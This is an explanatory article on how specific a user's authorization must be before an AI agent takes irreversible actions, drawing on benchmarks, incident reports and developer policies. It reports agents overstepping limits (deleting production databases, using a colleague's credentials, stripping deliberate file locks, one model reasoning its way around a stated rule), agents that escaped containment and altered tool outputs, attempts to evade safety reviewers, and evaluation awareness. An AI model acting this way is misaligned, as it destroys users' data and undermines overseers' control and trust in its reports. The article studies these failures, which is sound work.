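# How specific must a user's authorization be before an AI agent takes an irreversible action?

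## What counts as an authorization, and which actions are irreversible?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to act for a user, for example by deleting files, sending messages, buying things or changing settings. The user's authorization is what the user has permitted the agent to do. Instructions tend to be short, so agents often reach steps the user never mentioned, and some of those steps can't be undone. AI developers and researchers disagree about how closely the user's words must match such a step before the agent may take it.

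Suppose a user tells an agent to free up space on a drive that holds 400 files. "Do whatever you need" would be a blanket authorization, since it puts no limits on what the agent may do. "Delete anything in Downloads older than a year" is a broad authorization: it permits a described class of actions within stated limits. "Delete these 12 files", followed by a list, is item-specific, because it names the particular action and the particular things it affects. (The three grades come from medical research, where ethicists use them to sort the consent of tissue donors.)

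An authorization's scope is the set of actions it covers. The item-specific permission covers twelve deletions. The broad permission covers every file that fits the description, and the user may not know whether that is 5 files or 300. The blanket permission covers deleting all 400 files and arguably uninstalling programs too, since that also frees up space.

### Access and authorization

The language model inside an agent cannot access the drive directly. It outputs a tool call, which is structured text that names an operation and its inputs, such as "delete" and a file's location. The surrounding software then runs the call, blocks it or asks the user. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) calls this software the harness.

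Users can often choose among these outcomes in advance. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that the Claude chatbot had three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". In one trial under "Needs approval", Claude created an email draft without asking and, when questioned, said it had inferred permission from the prompt. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second model now reviews actions in the user's place by default in most interactive sessions, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes*.

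These mechanisms control access, meaning what the agent's credentials and tools let it do. Access is usually much broader than authorization. An agent that can delete one file on the drive can generally delete all 400. Shi and DiFranzo describe an office worker who tells a browser agent to "update the project". The worker's stored logins may open several other systems, and the agent could edit a coworker's record or read unrelated messages, but the instruction permits neither. A setting such as "Always allow" makes access harder to distinguish from authorization, because the user who chose it months ago was thinking about convenience and perhaps about one kind of file.

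### What a permission can specify

An authorization can be specific in more than one way. OAuth 2.0, the standard through which a user lets one online service act on an account at another, originally had services request access with a coarse label, such as read access to a profile. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell point out in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* that such labels cannot express "transfer 45 euros to Merchant A", or permission to read one directory and write to a single file. Their extension adds a structured record with fields for the actions, locations, kinds of data, particular resource and level of privilege. A payment record also holds the amount and the payee's account.

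A record grants every combination of the values in its fields, so one that lists "read" and "write" next to "contacts" and "photos" grants all four combinations. If the service should only read the contacts and only change the photos, it has to send two records. Ordinary sentences have the same problem. "Sort and delete things in Downloads and Documents" may or may not permit deletions in Documents.

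The most important dimensions of an agent's authorization are the operation, target, amount, recipient, means and period. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, suggests recording an agent's scope in fields for the allowed tools, the latest time, the maximum cost and any constraints on the tools, plus a free-text field. Every scope must include a time after which the agent stops. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant repeats the terms before spending anything: the dates, a hotel near Canary Wharf, a budget of $4,000, the saved travel account, and 24 hours to finish booking. Shi and DiFranzo would also include the people affected in the permission, so that a booking agent shows which travelers a change concerns.

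A permission can be exact on one dimension and leave another unspecified. "Delete these 12 files" specifies the operation and the target but not the means, which determines whether the files go to the trash or are permanently deleted. It also doesn't specify a period, so if the user edits one of the files after writing the list, the agent may delete work that did not exist when the user gave permission. The Downloads instruction is exact about the folder but vague about age, which could be measured from when a file was downloaded, last changed or last opened, and each measure can pick out a different set of files. "Spend up to 50 euros" limits the amount but leaves the choice of payee to the agent.

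Problems have already arisen when a user authorized a task without specifying how the agent could carry it out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching the system for other credentials, an example adapted from the company's incident log. The user had authorized the task, but probably not the use of someone else's credentials.

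### Kinds of irreversible action

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would cost more or take longer than the user would accept. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, groups such actions into categories meant to be recognizable to people without a software background: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Her scheme separately records whether an action affects only the user's own environment or also other people, money or the physical world. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act inside a person's online accounts, adds legally binding submissions to the list. Most of these actions fall into five kinds: destruction, disclosure, payment, legal commitment and effects on other people.

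The drive example involves destruction, which is often the easiest kind of irreversible harm to guard against because a backup made beforehand makes it less severe. A backup doesn't help with disclosure. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) puts any intended delivery of content to outsiders in its most severe class, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards, because the recipients may already know what it said. An agent can also disclose information while carrying out another task. When it tries to book a restaurant, it may give the user's address to a first provider, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the address stays disclosed if that booking fails. Even loading a web page can disclose information, as in an OpenAI example where the URL would contain the user's social security number.

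Payments vary in how reversible they are. A shop may refund a purchase in full, but a user who buys a nonrefundable ticket can get compensation at best. Legal commitments are harder for an agent to recognize, because a button marked "Submit" can look the same whether it saves a form or starts a formal procedure.

Any of the other four kinds can also involve effects on other people, which the user may not have the right to authorize. If the drive is shared, some of the 400 files may be a colleague's only copies, and the user can name such a file exactly and still have no right to give it up. Anthropic describes a user who said "cancel my job" on a shared computing cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else.

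### Degrees of reversibility

The five kinds describe what an action does, not how hard its effects are to repair. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible when no compensation exists "or its cost is prohibitive". This approach has roots in database research from the 1980s, when engineers paired each step of a long transaction with a second step that would compensate for it. What counts as prohibitive, and for whom, depends on the case.

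*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) defines an action as reversible within a budget *k* if further actions can restore the earlier state at a total cost of at most *k*. In its example of a shopping agent, every action costs 1 except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. Putting an item in the cart is reversible within a budget of 1, because the agent can remove it. If the agent has placed the order but the item hasn't shipped, the agent can get the item back in the cart at a cost of 3, by cancelling, searching again and adding the item again. After shipping, it has to return the item instead of cancelling, which raises the total to 12.

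Those figures assume that all goes well. If the item sells out before the agent can add it again, the agent has to search again, possibly many times, so the worst case has no upper limit. Canonaco and colleagues therefore distinguish the best-case recovery from the guaranteed one, and suggest that an agent may need human approval when no acceptable guarantee exists. The example also shows that timing matters, because the order itself does not change when the parcel leaves the warehouse, but the figure for undoing it quadruples.

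Who has to make the repair matters too. OpenAI prefers actions that the assistant can reverse on its own to those that take work from the user to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes that reflect the same concern, and suggest a policy for each. The last column of the table applies these classes to the drive.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example on the drive |
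|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Act | Listing the files by size |
| Restorable | Writing back a saved state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify | Moving a private file to the trash |
| Compensable | A further step at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Deleting an installer that the user can download again |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask for each action | Deleting a file that only the IT department can bring back |
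| Irreversible | No recovery or compensation exists | Never act autonomously | Erasing the only copy of a photo |

In this scheme, exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. In practice, even a good backup can fail. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, had a second writer change a different paragraph, and then restored the saved copy. This erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. A method that merged the two histories kept that work, but when both edits fell on the same line, the method had to stop and leave the conflict unresolved.

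An action's name doesn't reliably show whether it can be reversed. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives clearing a draft text field as an example of a fully reversible action. Waghmare and Sufi tested a similar action, closing a browser tab with an unsaved draft. Reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and it didn't restore text from a richer editor in any of the three.

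Their attempt to label tools in general was less reliable. Of the 536 tools in their registry, 203 change something, and the draft labels classed 115 of those as irreversible. When one of the two researchers rated a sample, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe. With a single reviewer, this comparison can't show which labels are right, but it suggests that people following a rule like "always ask before an irreversible action" would often disagree about when it applies.

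### Must the user name each item?

Some people want the user to decide exactly which item is affected before the agent does anything permanent. *Delegation Rights* calls for authorization that is explicit, granular, task-specific and revocable, with separate confirmation for irreversible transfers and the deletion of important data. The automatic reviewer in Claude Code interprets the user's words strictly. Anthropic writes that "everything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise". A request to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work in a software project, does not permit the agent to choose a batch of branches on a shared server and delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. General words often have two or three reasonable readings, and a deletion based on the wrong one cannot be undone.

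Others hold that a clear general instruction is enough. OpenAI writes that confirming every step "would often be impractical", and that an effective assistant must sometimes fill in missing details. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects models to fill in these details autonomously while controlling their effects on the world. A user who has to name 300 old files has already done most of the task themselves. Too many questions also make users less attentive, which is known as approval fatigue, and asking does little to protect a user who approves everything by habit.

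*MobileGrail* (2026), a paper on safety checks for agents that operate phones, takes a middle position. Under its protocol, the user's request sets the scope and the agent may fill in details within it. For example, if the user wants a hotel's address in a calendar entry, the agent may look it up in the booking confirmation. "Do what Ella tells you" does not permit a new transfer to Ella's account, but explicit permission to pay Ella up to a stated amount does.

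Neither company follows its position strictly. One of Anthropic's optional modes lets Claude Code delete most files inside the working directory without asking, which is a broad authorization limited by location. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the assistant to delete promotional emails from the last six months, and the approved response is to suggest archiving them instead and wait for an answer. That request is about as specific as the Downloads instruction.

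Much of the disagreement seems to be about who selects the items. "Free up space" leaves the selection to the agent, so on the strict reading its choices lack authorization. "Anything in Downloads older than a year" leaves the agent far less to choose, because once it knows which date to use, the user's rule determines the files. A requirement to name every item would forbid the agent from acting on either instruction. The best case for such a requirement is a tax document that the user saved to Downloads eighteen months ago and forgot. The agent would be following the Downloads instruction correctly if it deleted the document, but the user would have said no if asked about it. However, the user might not have noticed the document in a list of 300 file names.

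## How often do AI agents go beyond what the user authorized?

In the best-known cases of losses caused by AI agents, the agent did something the user had not permitted, usually while trying to finish the user's task. Researchers call this an overeager action. Estimates of how often it happens range from fewer than one in 10,000 model responses to more than nine in ten test runs, and much of that variation comes from differences in what the studies counted.

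### What went wrong in the known incidents

Some agents break prohibitions already in force. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, a software development platform, deleted a live database with 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 on companies. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. If the agent had asked to delete that database by name, the user would almost certainly have refused. But asking would have prevented the deletion only if the harness had blocked the command until the user answered, because an agent that ignores a freeze can also ignore an instruction to ask first.

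In 2026, a Cursor coding agent running a Claude model erased the production database of the company PocketOS while working on a migration. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that no confirmation prompt appeared before the destructive command, which also removed the backup stored on the same volume. This looks like the strongest case for asking the user about the specific item to be deleted, although the wording would have mattered, because "Delete this volume?" doesn't tell the user that the backup is on it.

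*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, mistakenly deleted emails belonging to a director of AI alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. If the agent had first listed the messages and waited for her answer, she might have caught the error by reading the list.

Asking the user about a specific item doesn't protect them when the command does more than the question describes. On Windows, a junction is an entry in one folder that leads to another folder, and a deletion that follows it destroys the files there. In September 2026, an agent's deletion reached 48,000 files through junctions. If a user approves "delete the test copy" and the copy contains a junction to the original, a deletion that follows the junction destroys the original too. To prevent this, the agent or its harness has to work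 out which files the command will reach before asking the user.

Agents also overstep in how they carry out a task. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) cites a case from OpenAI's own reports in which GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job. The user had asked only for the job to be kept alive. If the agent had asked for permission to restart the job, the user would probably have agreed without learning about the tokens.

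It is often hard to establish why an agent acted as it did, partly because people rely on the agent's own explanation. In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) discusses recent complaints that Claude was silently sabotaging projects and argues that a model's apology is not evidence of anything. Logs can also be misleading if the agent can write to them. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of a breach in which OpenAI agents that had escaped containment broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, the agents had altered what their tool calls returned.

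### Does it help to state the limits?

Incidents alone can't show how often agents go too far, because nobody counts the tasks that went well. OverEager-Bench, the benchmark in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measures this rate by giving coding agents ordinary requests in folders where a hasty agent will go too far. In one scenario, the user casually asks the agent to clean up five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old settings file with the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

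Qu and colleagues call a run overeager if the agent takes at least one action that the request didn't authorize, even implicitly, and that either changes something or reads a location the researchers had marked as sensitive. They classify each run by applying fixed rules to a log of the agent's commands and snapshots of the files before and after. A run doesn't count as overeager if the agent only considers an unauthorized action.

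The benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs across four products: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands. Each product can run on models from other developers, and the study used six: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-4.6. All six are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and the GPT-6 models.

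A smaller set of 76 scenarios tested the effect of telling the agent its limits. Each scenario had two prompts, identical except that one included a "Scope of consent" block stating what the user permitted. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent overstepped. All of these runs were in Claude Code.

| Model running in Claude Code | Scope stated | Statement removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
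| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The paper's headline figure for Claude Code, a rise from 0.0% to 17.1% (13 of 76 runs), therefore comes from tests with GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The rise for Anthropic's model was a little smaller.

The authors think an agent that sees the statement of scope stops working out where the boundary lies and only matches its actions against the text. They conclude that a benchmark that states the scope can't measure whether agents infer it. That conclusion seems right, but the experiment doesn't establish their explanation of the agent's behavior, because the statement also adds information. A casual request to tidy a folder leaves it unclear whether old settings files count as clutter, and a person would make fewer mistakes with the statement too. An experiment could separate the two explanations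 by using a statement that mentions some limits and omits others that are just as obvious. An agent that only matches text should then respect the stated limits and break the omitted ones. Which explanation is right matters for broad authorization, because a user who sets limits for a class of actions will always leave some out.

The effect is also smaller in the full benchmark, where the scenarios varied in how clearly they marked the boundary and in four other respects, such as the number of distracting files. Running in Claude Code, GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of runs with no indication of scope, 12.2% with a hint in a project file and 11.8% with an explicit statement of what was out of bounds. For MiniMax-M2.7, the figures were 13.2%, 12.2% and 10.1%. Both models overstepped less as the boundary became clearer, but differences this small could easily be due to chance. The paper describes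 the 76 paired scenarios as a hand-curated pilot whose results give an upper bound. It also reports that results on that set were unstable. Without the statement, MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped 21.1% of the time in an earlier run and 6.6% in another.

Human reviewers found the rules somewhat strict. Two of them checked 50 runs, 25 of which the rules had flagged. They upheld 19 of those flags and found no overstepping that the rules had missed. The other six flags all came from one type of scenario, where a file can change between the agent's check and its action. That type accounted for roughly one in six of the flagged runs in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, so the published rates for these products are probably a little high.

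An agent that oversteps more often doesn't necessarily do more serious damage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code had the highest rate of overstepping in the study, 27.7%, but committed only 14 violations that the benchmark labels critical, such as deleting the last copy of the credentials. Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI had a lower rate, 16.9%, but committed 55 critical violations, which is the worse result for someone worried about irreversible actions.

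### Do products that ask overstep less?

The largest differences in OverEager-Bench are between products. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which Qu and colleagues class as permissive, overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. OpenHands, which they describe as asking before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but 1.1% inside OpenHands. OpenHands also completed 74.8% of its tasks, slightly more than any of the others, although it had twice as much time per task and its run count excludes runs that timed out.

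The comparison is weaker evidence for asking than it looks, because the products also differ in the instructions they give the model and the tools they provide. The study also ran agents with permission gates disabled, so its figures don't include the effect of Claude Code's automatic reviewer.

A repeat of the benchmark broke the results down by type of scenario. In the 25 cleanup scenarios, the type closest to deleting old files from a drive, OpenHands overstepped in 20.0% of runs, more than Claude Code (8.0%) and Codex CLI (9.3%) but less than Gemini CLI (36.0%). The samples are small and the products did not all run the same models, but these are the tasks in which asking the user about a particular file ought to help.

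SNARE, a second benchmark from some of the same researchers, was designed to provoke overeager behavior, and it reverses the ranking. Qu and colleagues ran each of 20 combinations of product and model 500 times. The software steered many runs toward the kinds of scenario in which agents had already overstepped. It also added one or two nudges to the prompt or the files. The agents overstepped in 1,951 of 10,000 runs, or 19.5%. OpenHands overstepped most often, averaging 36.2% across models and peaking at 57.2% with GLM-5.

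| Product | OverEager-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | SNARE, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | SNARE, average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% | 14.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% | 16.1% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% | 11.2% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% | 36.2% |

The scoring may be part of the explanation. SNARE also flags any run that leaves behind an unrequested file or removes an existing one, even if the user would have been happy with the change. A product that tends to leave working files behind would do badly on this rule without doing much harm. The nudges and the steering probably matter too, but the paper doesn't separate their effects. In both studies, the product matters more than the model. In SNARE, it accounts for 56% of the explained variation in the rate, compared with 21% for the model alone. Neither study shows that asking is the feature responsible.

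### What happens in realistic sessions

Another weakness of staged folders is that a capable model may notice that the situation is artificial. Lim and Neo tried to avoid this by taking 100 real coding sessions from a public collection, cutting each one partway through, and having another AI model write the user's next messages and the results of the agent's commands. Each session led into three situations, and they tested Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, GPT-5.6 Terra from OpenAI and DeepSeek V4 Pro in each one, for a total of 900 audits. A judge model could not reliably tell the continuations from the real sessions. Only five of the 900 transcripts contained even an uncertain sign that the agent suspected a test.

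In the first situation, the user only asks questions, such as why some code is slow, and never requests a change. Kimi K3 still changed files in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When one user asked how feasible something was, DeepSeek replied that it was fully feasible and already implemented. Some of these edits were trivial. A person checked ten of the judge's verdicts and disagreed with three, all involving edits to comments or documentation, which the judge had been instructed to count.

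In the second situation, the user's own login fails while the agent is submitting work, and a colleague's valid login is in a nearby file. Depending on the model, agents used the colleague's login in only 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, and DeepSeek did so most often. These figures may understate the risk, because in some sessions the agent never found the login. Mistakes were also hardest to undo in this situation. After DeepSeek submitted work from a colleague's account, the simulated user objected that the colleague and her team would get a notification and that the work now carried her name. He asked the agent to close the submission or leave it to him, and the agent closed it by switching into her account again.

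The rates were by far the highest in the third situation, where the agent needs to edit a file and finds that it is read-only. The models got around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, usually by changing the file's permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra did so most often. In one session it found a deliberate lock on the file, removed it, and described this as a routine repair. An approval request worded the same way would have told the user very little. Still, unlocking a file is normally easy to reverse, and these sessions included no statement that the lock was intentional, so an agent could reasonably have taken it for a fault.

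To test that possibility, Lim and Neo reran the same 100 sessions with a rule in the project's instructions against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer bypassed the protection in any of the 100 sessions, but Kimi K3 still did in 13. In one of those 13, it acknowledged the rule as "a hard constraint", reasoned that it therefore had to work around the rule, and tried several ways to do so.

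Without the rule, two of the three models chose to finish the task when in doubt. A general prohibition that named no particular file was enough to change that. This effect is much larger than the one in the full OverEager-Bench, perhaps because the rule described exactly the action the agents were inclined to take. It is hard to see how a more detailed authorization would help with Kimi K3, which read the limit and looked for a way past it, but a harness that refused the command would help.

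The study has three limitations. The tool results were invented, so no real files were at risk. The models that wrote the continuations and judged them belong to the same family as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which could have affected that model's scores. All the sessions began with Claude Code running Claude models, so each agent was continuing work that another model had started.

### What developers report about newer models

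Developers publish test results and monitoring data when they release a model, usually in a document called a system card. These figures cover much more recent models than OverEager-Bench does, and many show improvement.

One of Anthropic's tests measures how often a model takes destructive actions in a simulated production system. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 8.2%, and Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, 0.8%. Mythos Preview still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake, according to the same summary.

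After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of whether a model stays within its limits when given a task it may be unable to finish. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used in its products, went past the authorized target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The strength of the second result depends on the number of attempts, since even after 100 attempts without a failure, the true rate could still be about 3%. In more ordinary browsing and office tasks, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra "significantly less likely" than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including unauthorized transactions and data loss.

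Another comparison used more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks like those OpenAI's staff give to Codex. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's summary, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many high-severity warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. It never tried to get around the automatic reviewer that checks its actions, compared with a rate of 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The lowest rates come from monitoring real use inside a company. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model occasionally tried to circumvent safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to gain illegitimate access to a service. Together, these attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the same upper limit for a class of actions that included starting helper agents with their permission checks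 disabled. In both cases, Anthropic concludes that the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no goal of its own.

A completion is a single response from the model, and one task can take hundreds of them. If every task takes 200 completions and each has an independent 0.01% chance of containing an unwanted action, about 2% of tasks will include at least one such action. Real failures probably cluster in difficult tasks, which would make the share of affected tasks lower but the risk in difficult tasks higher. The monitors were also designed to detect a narrower set of actions than OverEager-Bench counts. Deleting two project files during a cleanup, for example, would not clearly qualify.

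Much higher rates have appeared under unusual conditions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a simulated target, leaving internet access on and turning the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations. An office worker is unlikely to create similar conditions, but the case shows that a recent model crossed a boundary its testers had taken for granted.

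The system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of the user's goals. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found indications that it is aware such actions are transgressive while it takes them. If so, some oversteps are not misreadings of the user's words. More exact wording can correct a misunderstanding about which files to delete, but it adds little if the model already recognizes that it is going too far.

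### From test rates to ordinary use

None of these figures measures how likely an agent is to exceed its authorization in ordinary use. The benchmarks deliberately overrepresent situations where an agent could overstep. Every OverEager-Bench scenario contains something the agent could wrongly touch, and Qu and colleagues state that SNARE measures how often overstepping can be elicited, not how common it is. Company monitoring can undercount overstepping because it includes only the cases the monitor detects.

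Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Anthropic scored audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that 43% of the transcripts showed these signs, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, and that the company offers little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changes as a result. A model that suspects a test might be more careful, or it might treat a deletion as harmless because it doesn't believe the files are real.

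In the benchmarks, the designer decides what the user authorized, but in ordinary use there is often no agreed answer. If an agent changes a file after being asked why the code is slow, one user would consider it overeager, while another would have been annoyed to receive only an explanation.

Some failures don't appear in the data. OverEager-Bench includes 24 scenarios about confusing things with similar names, like the cluster job in Anthropic's example, and in the repeat run none of the products triggered a rule in any of them. Qu and colleagues attribute such zeros to gaps in their rules and logs, which can miss, for instance, a change made on a remote service. The benchmark also mostly covers software work. It has 25 scenarios about messages and other communication, with rates between 0% and 4%, and none of its 24 types involves spending money, so it doesn't measure how often an agent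 buys the wrong ticket.

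## How do AI developers decide whether a request covers an action?

In ordinary use, an agent has only the user's message, often a sentence or two, so its developer has to give it a way to tell whether that message covers the next step. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their methods. In OpenAI's method, the agent and the user agree on limits before the work starts. Anthropic trains its models to use judgment, and its coding agent also has a second model check the riskier actions against a stricter rule.

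### OpenAI's agreed scope

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) required the assistant to work within a "scope of autonomy" that both it and the user understood. The scope had to establish which smaller goals the assistant could pursue, which side effects were acceptable and when it had to stop and ask. Side effects included spending money, sending emails, deleting files and gaining access to more systems.

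A scope can come from a setting as well as a conversation. In one example, the user has connected ChatGPT to a coding app and chosen to have changes applied automatically. When the user asks it to fix a memory leak, the assistant edits the code immediately because the setting already permits it. For larger tasks, such as the London trip, the assistant drafts the scope and the user corrects or confirms it, much as a consulting firm agrees on a project's scope with its client.

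OpenAI suggested recording the terms of an authorization in fields so that the platform could enforce its scope and audit it later. The fields for tools, time, cost and constraints all set limits. A list of particular files would probably have to go in the free-text field, so the record suits broad authorization best. For the drive with 400 files, the record could allow the deletion tool, limit it to files in Downloads older than a year, and expire at the end of the afternoon. The harness could then block a deletion in Documents without interpreting the user's words.

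The assistant had no discretion to act outside the scope. OpenAI wrote that "no exceptions apply", even for a step that seems to be in the user's best interest. If the best London itinerary cost $4,050 and the budget was $4,000, the assistant would have to ask about the extra $50, even though most travelers would agree to it. An exception for helpful steps would excuse most of what the benchmarks count as overstepping, since an overeager agent usually takes an extra step because it seems helpful. The assistant needed explicit authorization for a few activities, including hacking, deception and starting helper agents.

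An agreed scope still needs interpretation because it is expressed in words. OpenAI told the assistant to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording, but not to pursue goals in ways that weren't "directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". In its example, a user is having trouble with a peer. The assistant can suggest how to approach the peer, but it must never message the peer on its own to resolve the matter, even if the user would probably be grateful.

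When the user's preferences remain unclear, the assistant could make reasonable assumptions, as long as the result would be acceptable in every plausible scenario. For the Downloads instruction, that would mean deleting only files that the user downloaded, last changed and last opened more than a year ago. Some old files would stay on the drive, and the user could deal with them later. This method handles ambiguous words well, but it would still delete the forgotten tax document, which is old by all three dates.

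### The email clean-up

OpenAI's example of an email clean-up shows how it wanted these rules to work for actions that are hard to undo. The user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and to delete "old promotional emails from the last 6 months". In the approved response, the assistant offers to find the newsletters the user hasn't opened in months and show a list before unsubscribing. It also offers to archive the promotional emails, then asks whether the user wants anything handled differently.

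The list makes sense because the user left the selection to the assistant. "Newsletters I don't read" requires the assistant to judge the user's reading habits, and a person may skip a school newsletter for months and still want to receive it. The user gave a rule for promotional emails, but "old" and "from the last 6 months" could mean everything that arrived within six months or everything that arrived before then. An assistant that picked the wrong reading would delete the wrong emails. If it archived them instead, the user could move them back.

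In the response that OpenAI labels a violation, the assistant starts unsubscribing and deleting in bulk, without showing what will be affected or "asking for confirmation on borderline cases". That phrase suggests that OpenAI did not expect the assistant to ask about each email. One question about the plan, and perhaps a few about doubtful senders, would be enough. With the proposed archiving, though, a user who wanted the messages deleted to free up storage or because they were embarrassing has to repeat a request that was already fairly clear.

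### What changed in the 2026 versions

OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. An August 2026 update, described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, mainly covered other subjects, such as how models should handle false premises. On October 29, 2026, the company published a larger revision organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

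Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, but he found changes that bear on authorization. The principle about controlling side effects used to be at the "root" level, so neither users nor developers could override it. It is now at the "user" level, so a user can override it, but only explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although he reports an assessment by Claude Opus that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do.

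OpenAI lets hints and context override its weakest rules, which it calls guidelines, but only an explicit instruction can override a user-level rule, such as the caution about side effects. "Delete them permanently, I don't need a backup" would be explicit enough, but "Do whatever you need" probably wouldn't, because the user may not have had side effects in mind.

A new passage, which Mowshowitz quotes, covers users who might regret what they ask for. If someone wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it later, but it must not act as if the user had already made a choice that it only expects them to make. So it can't refuse to send the email on the grounds that the user will be sorry. The passage should also rule out deleting a folder on the grounds that the user would surely agree, which is how an agent might justify many overeager actions. Another addition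 bars the model from getting around a restriction through delegation or indirect action.

All of these statements describe how the models should behave. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI acknowledges its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. Cornelißen adds that only actual use can show how closely they follow it.

### Judgment in Claude's constitution

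Anthropic relies less on written rules for the model itself. It uses *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, in training its Claude models and treats it as the final statement of what it wants them to be like. The document generally favors cultivating judgment that a model can apply to each situation over giving it clear rules, because rules often fail to anticipate a situation and can do harm when followed rigidly. It compares Claude to an experienced senior professional, whom people trust to work without a checklist.

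AI developers also worry about what a model learns from a narrow rule. If Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't help the person, Claude might come to see itself as something that cares more about covering itself than about the person's needs. By the same reasoning, an agent that learned to ask before every deletion might also learn to shift responsibility to the user, and could then ask pointless questions in other tasks.

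Askell and Carlsmith also write that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and that the risks of excessive caution are as real as the risk of harm. They think failing to help usually has a downside, though it is sometimes worth accepting. They do rank human oversight above helpfulness, so an agent should not undermine a person with the proper authority who tells it to stop, even to finish a task.

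Anthropic's constitution says firm rules make most sense when errors are so severe that predictability becomes critical, when individual judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Irreversible actions by an agent can meet all three conditions. Nobody can restore a deleted photo if it was the only copy, models overstep often enough in tests to cast doubt on their judgment, and a web page can contain instructions planted to manipulate the agent. So there is a good case, even under Anthropic's general approach, for a firmer rule about deleting and paying than about searching and drafting.

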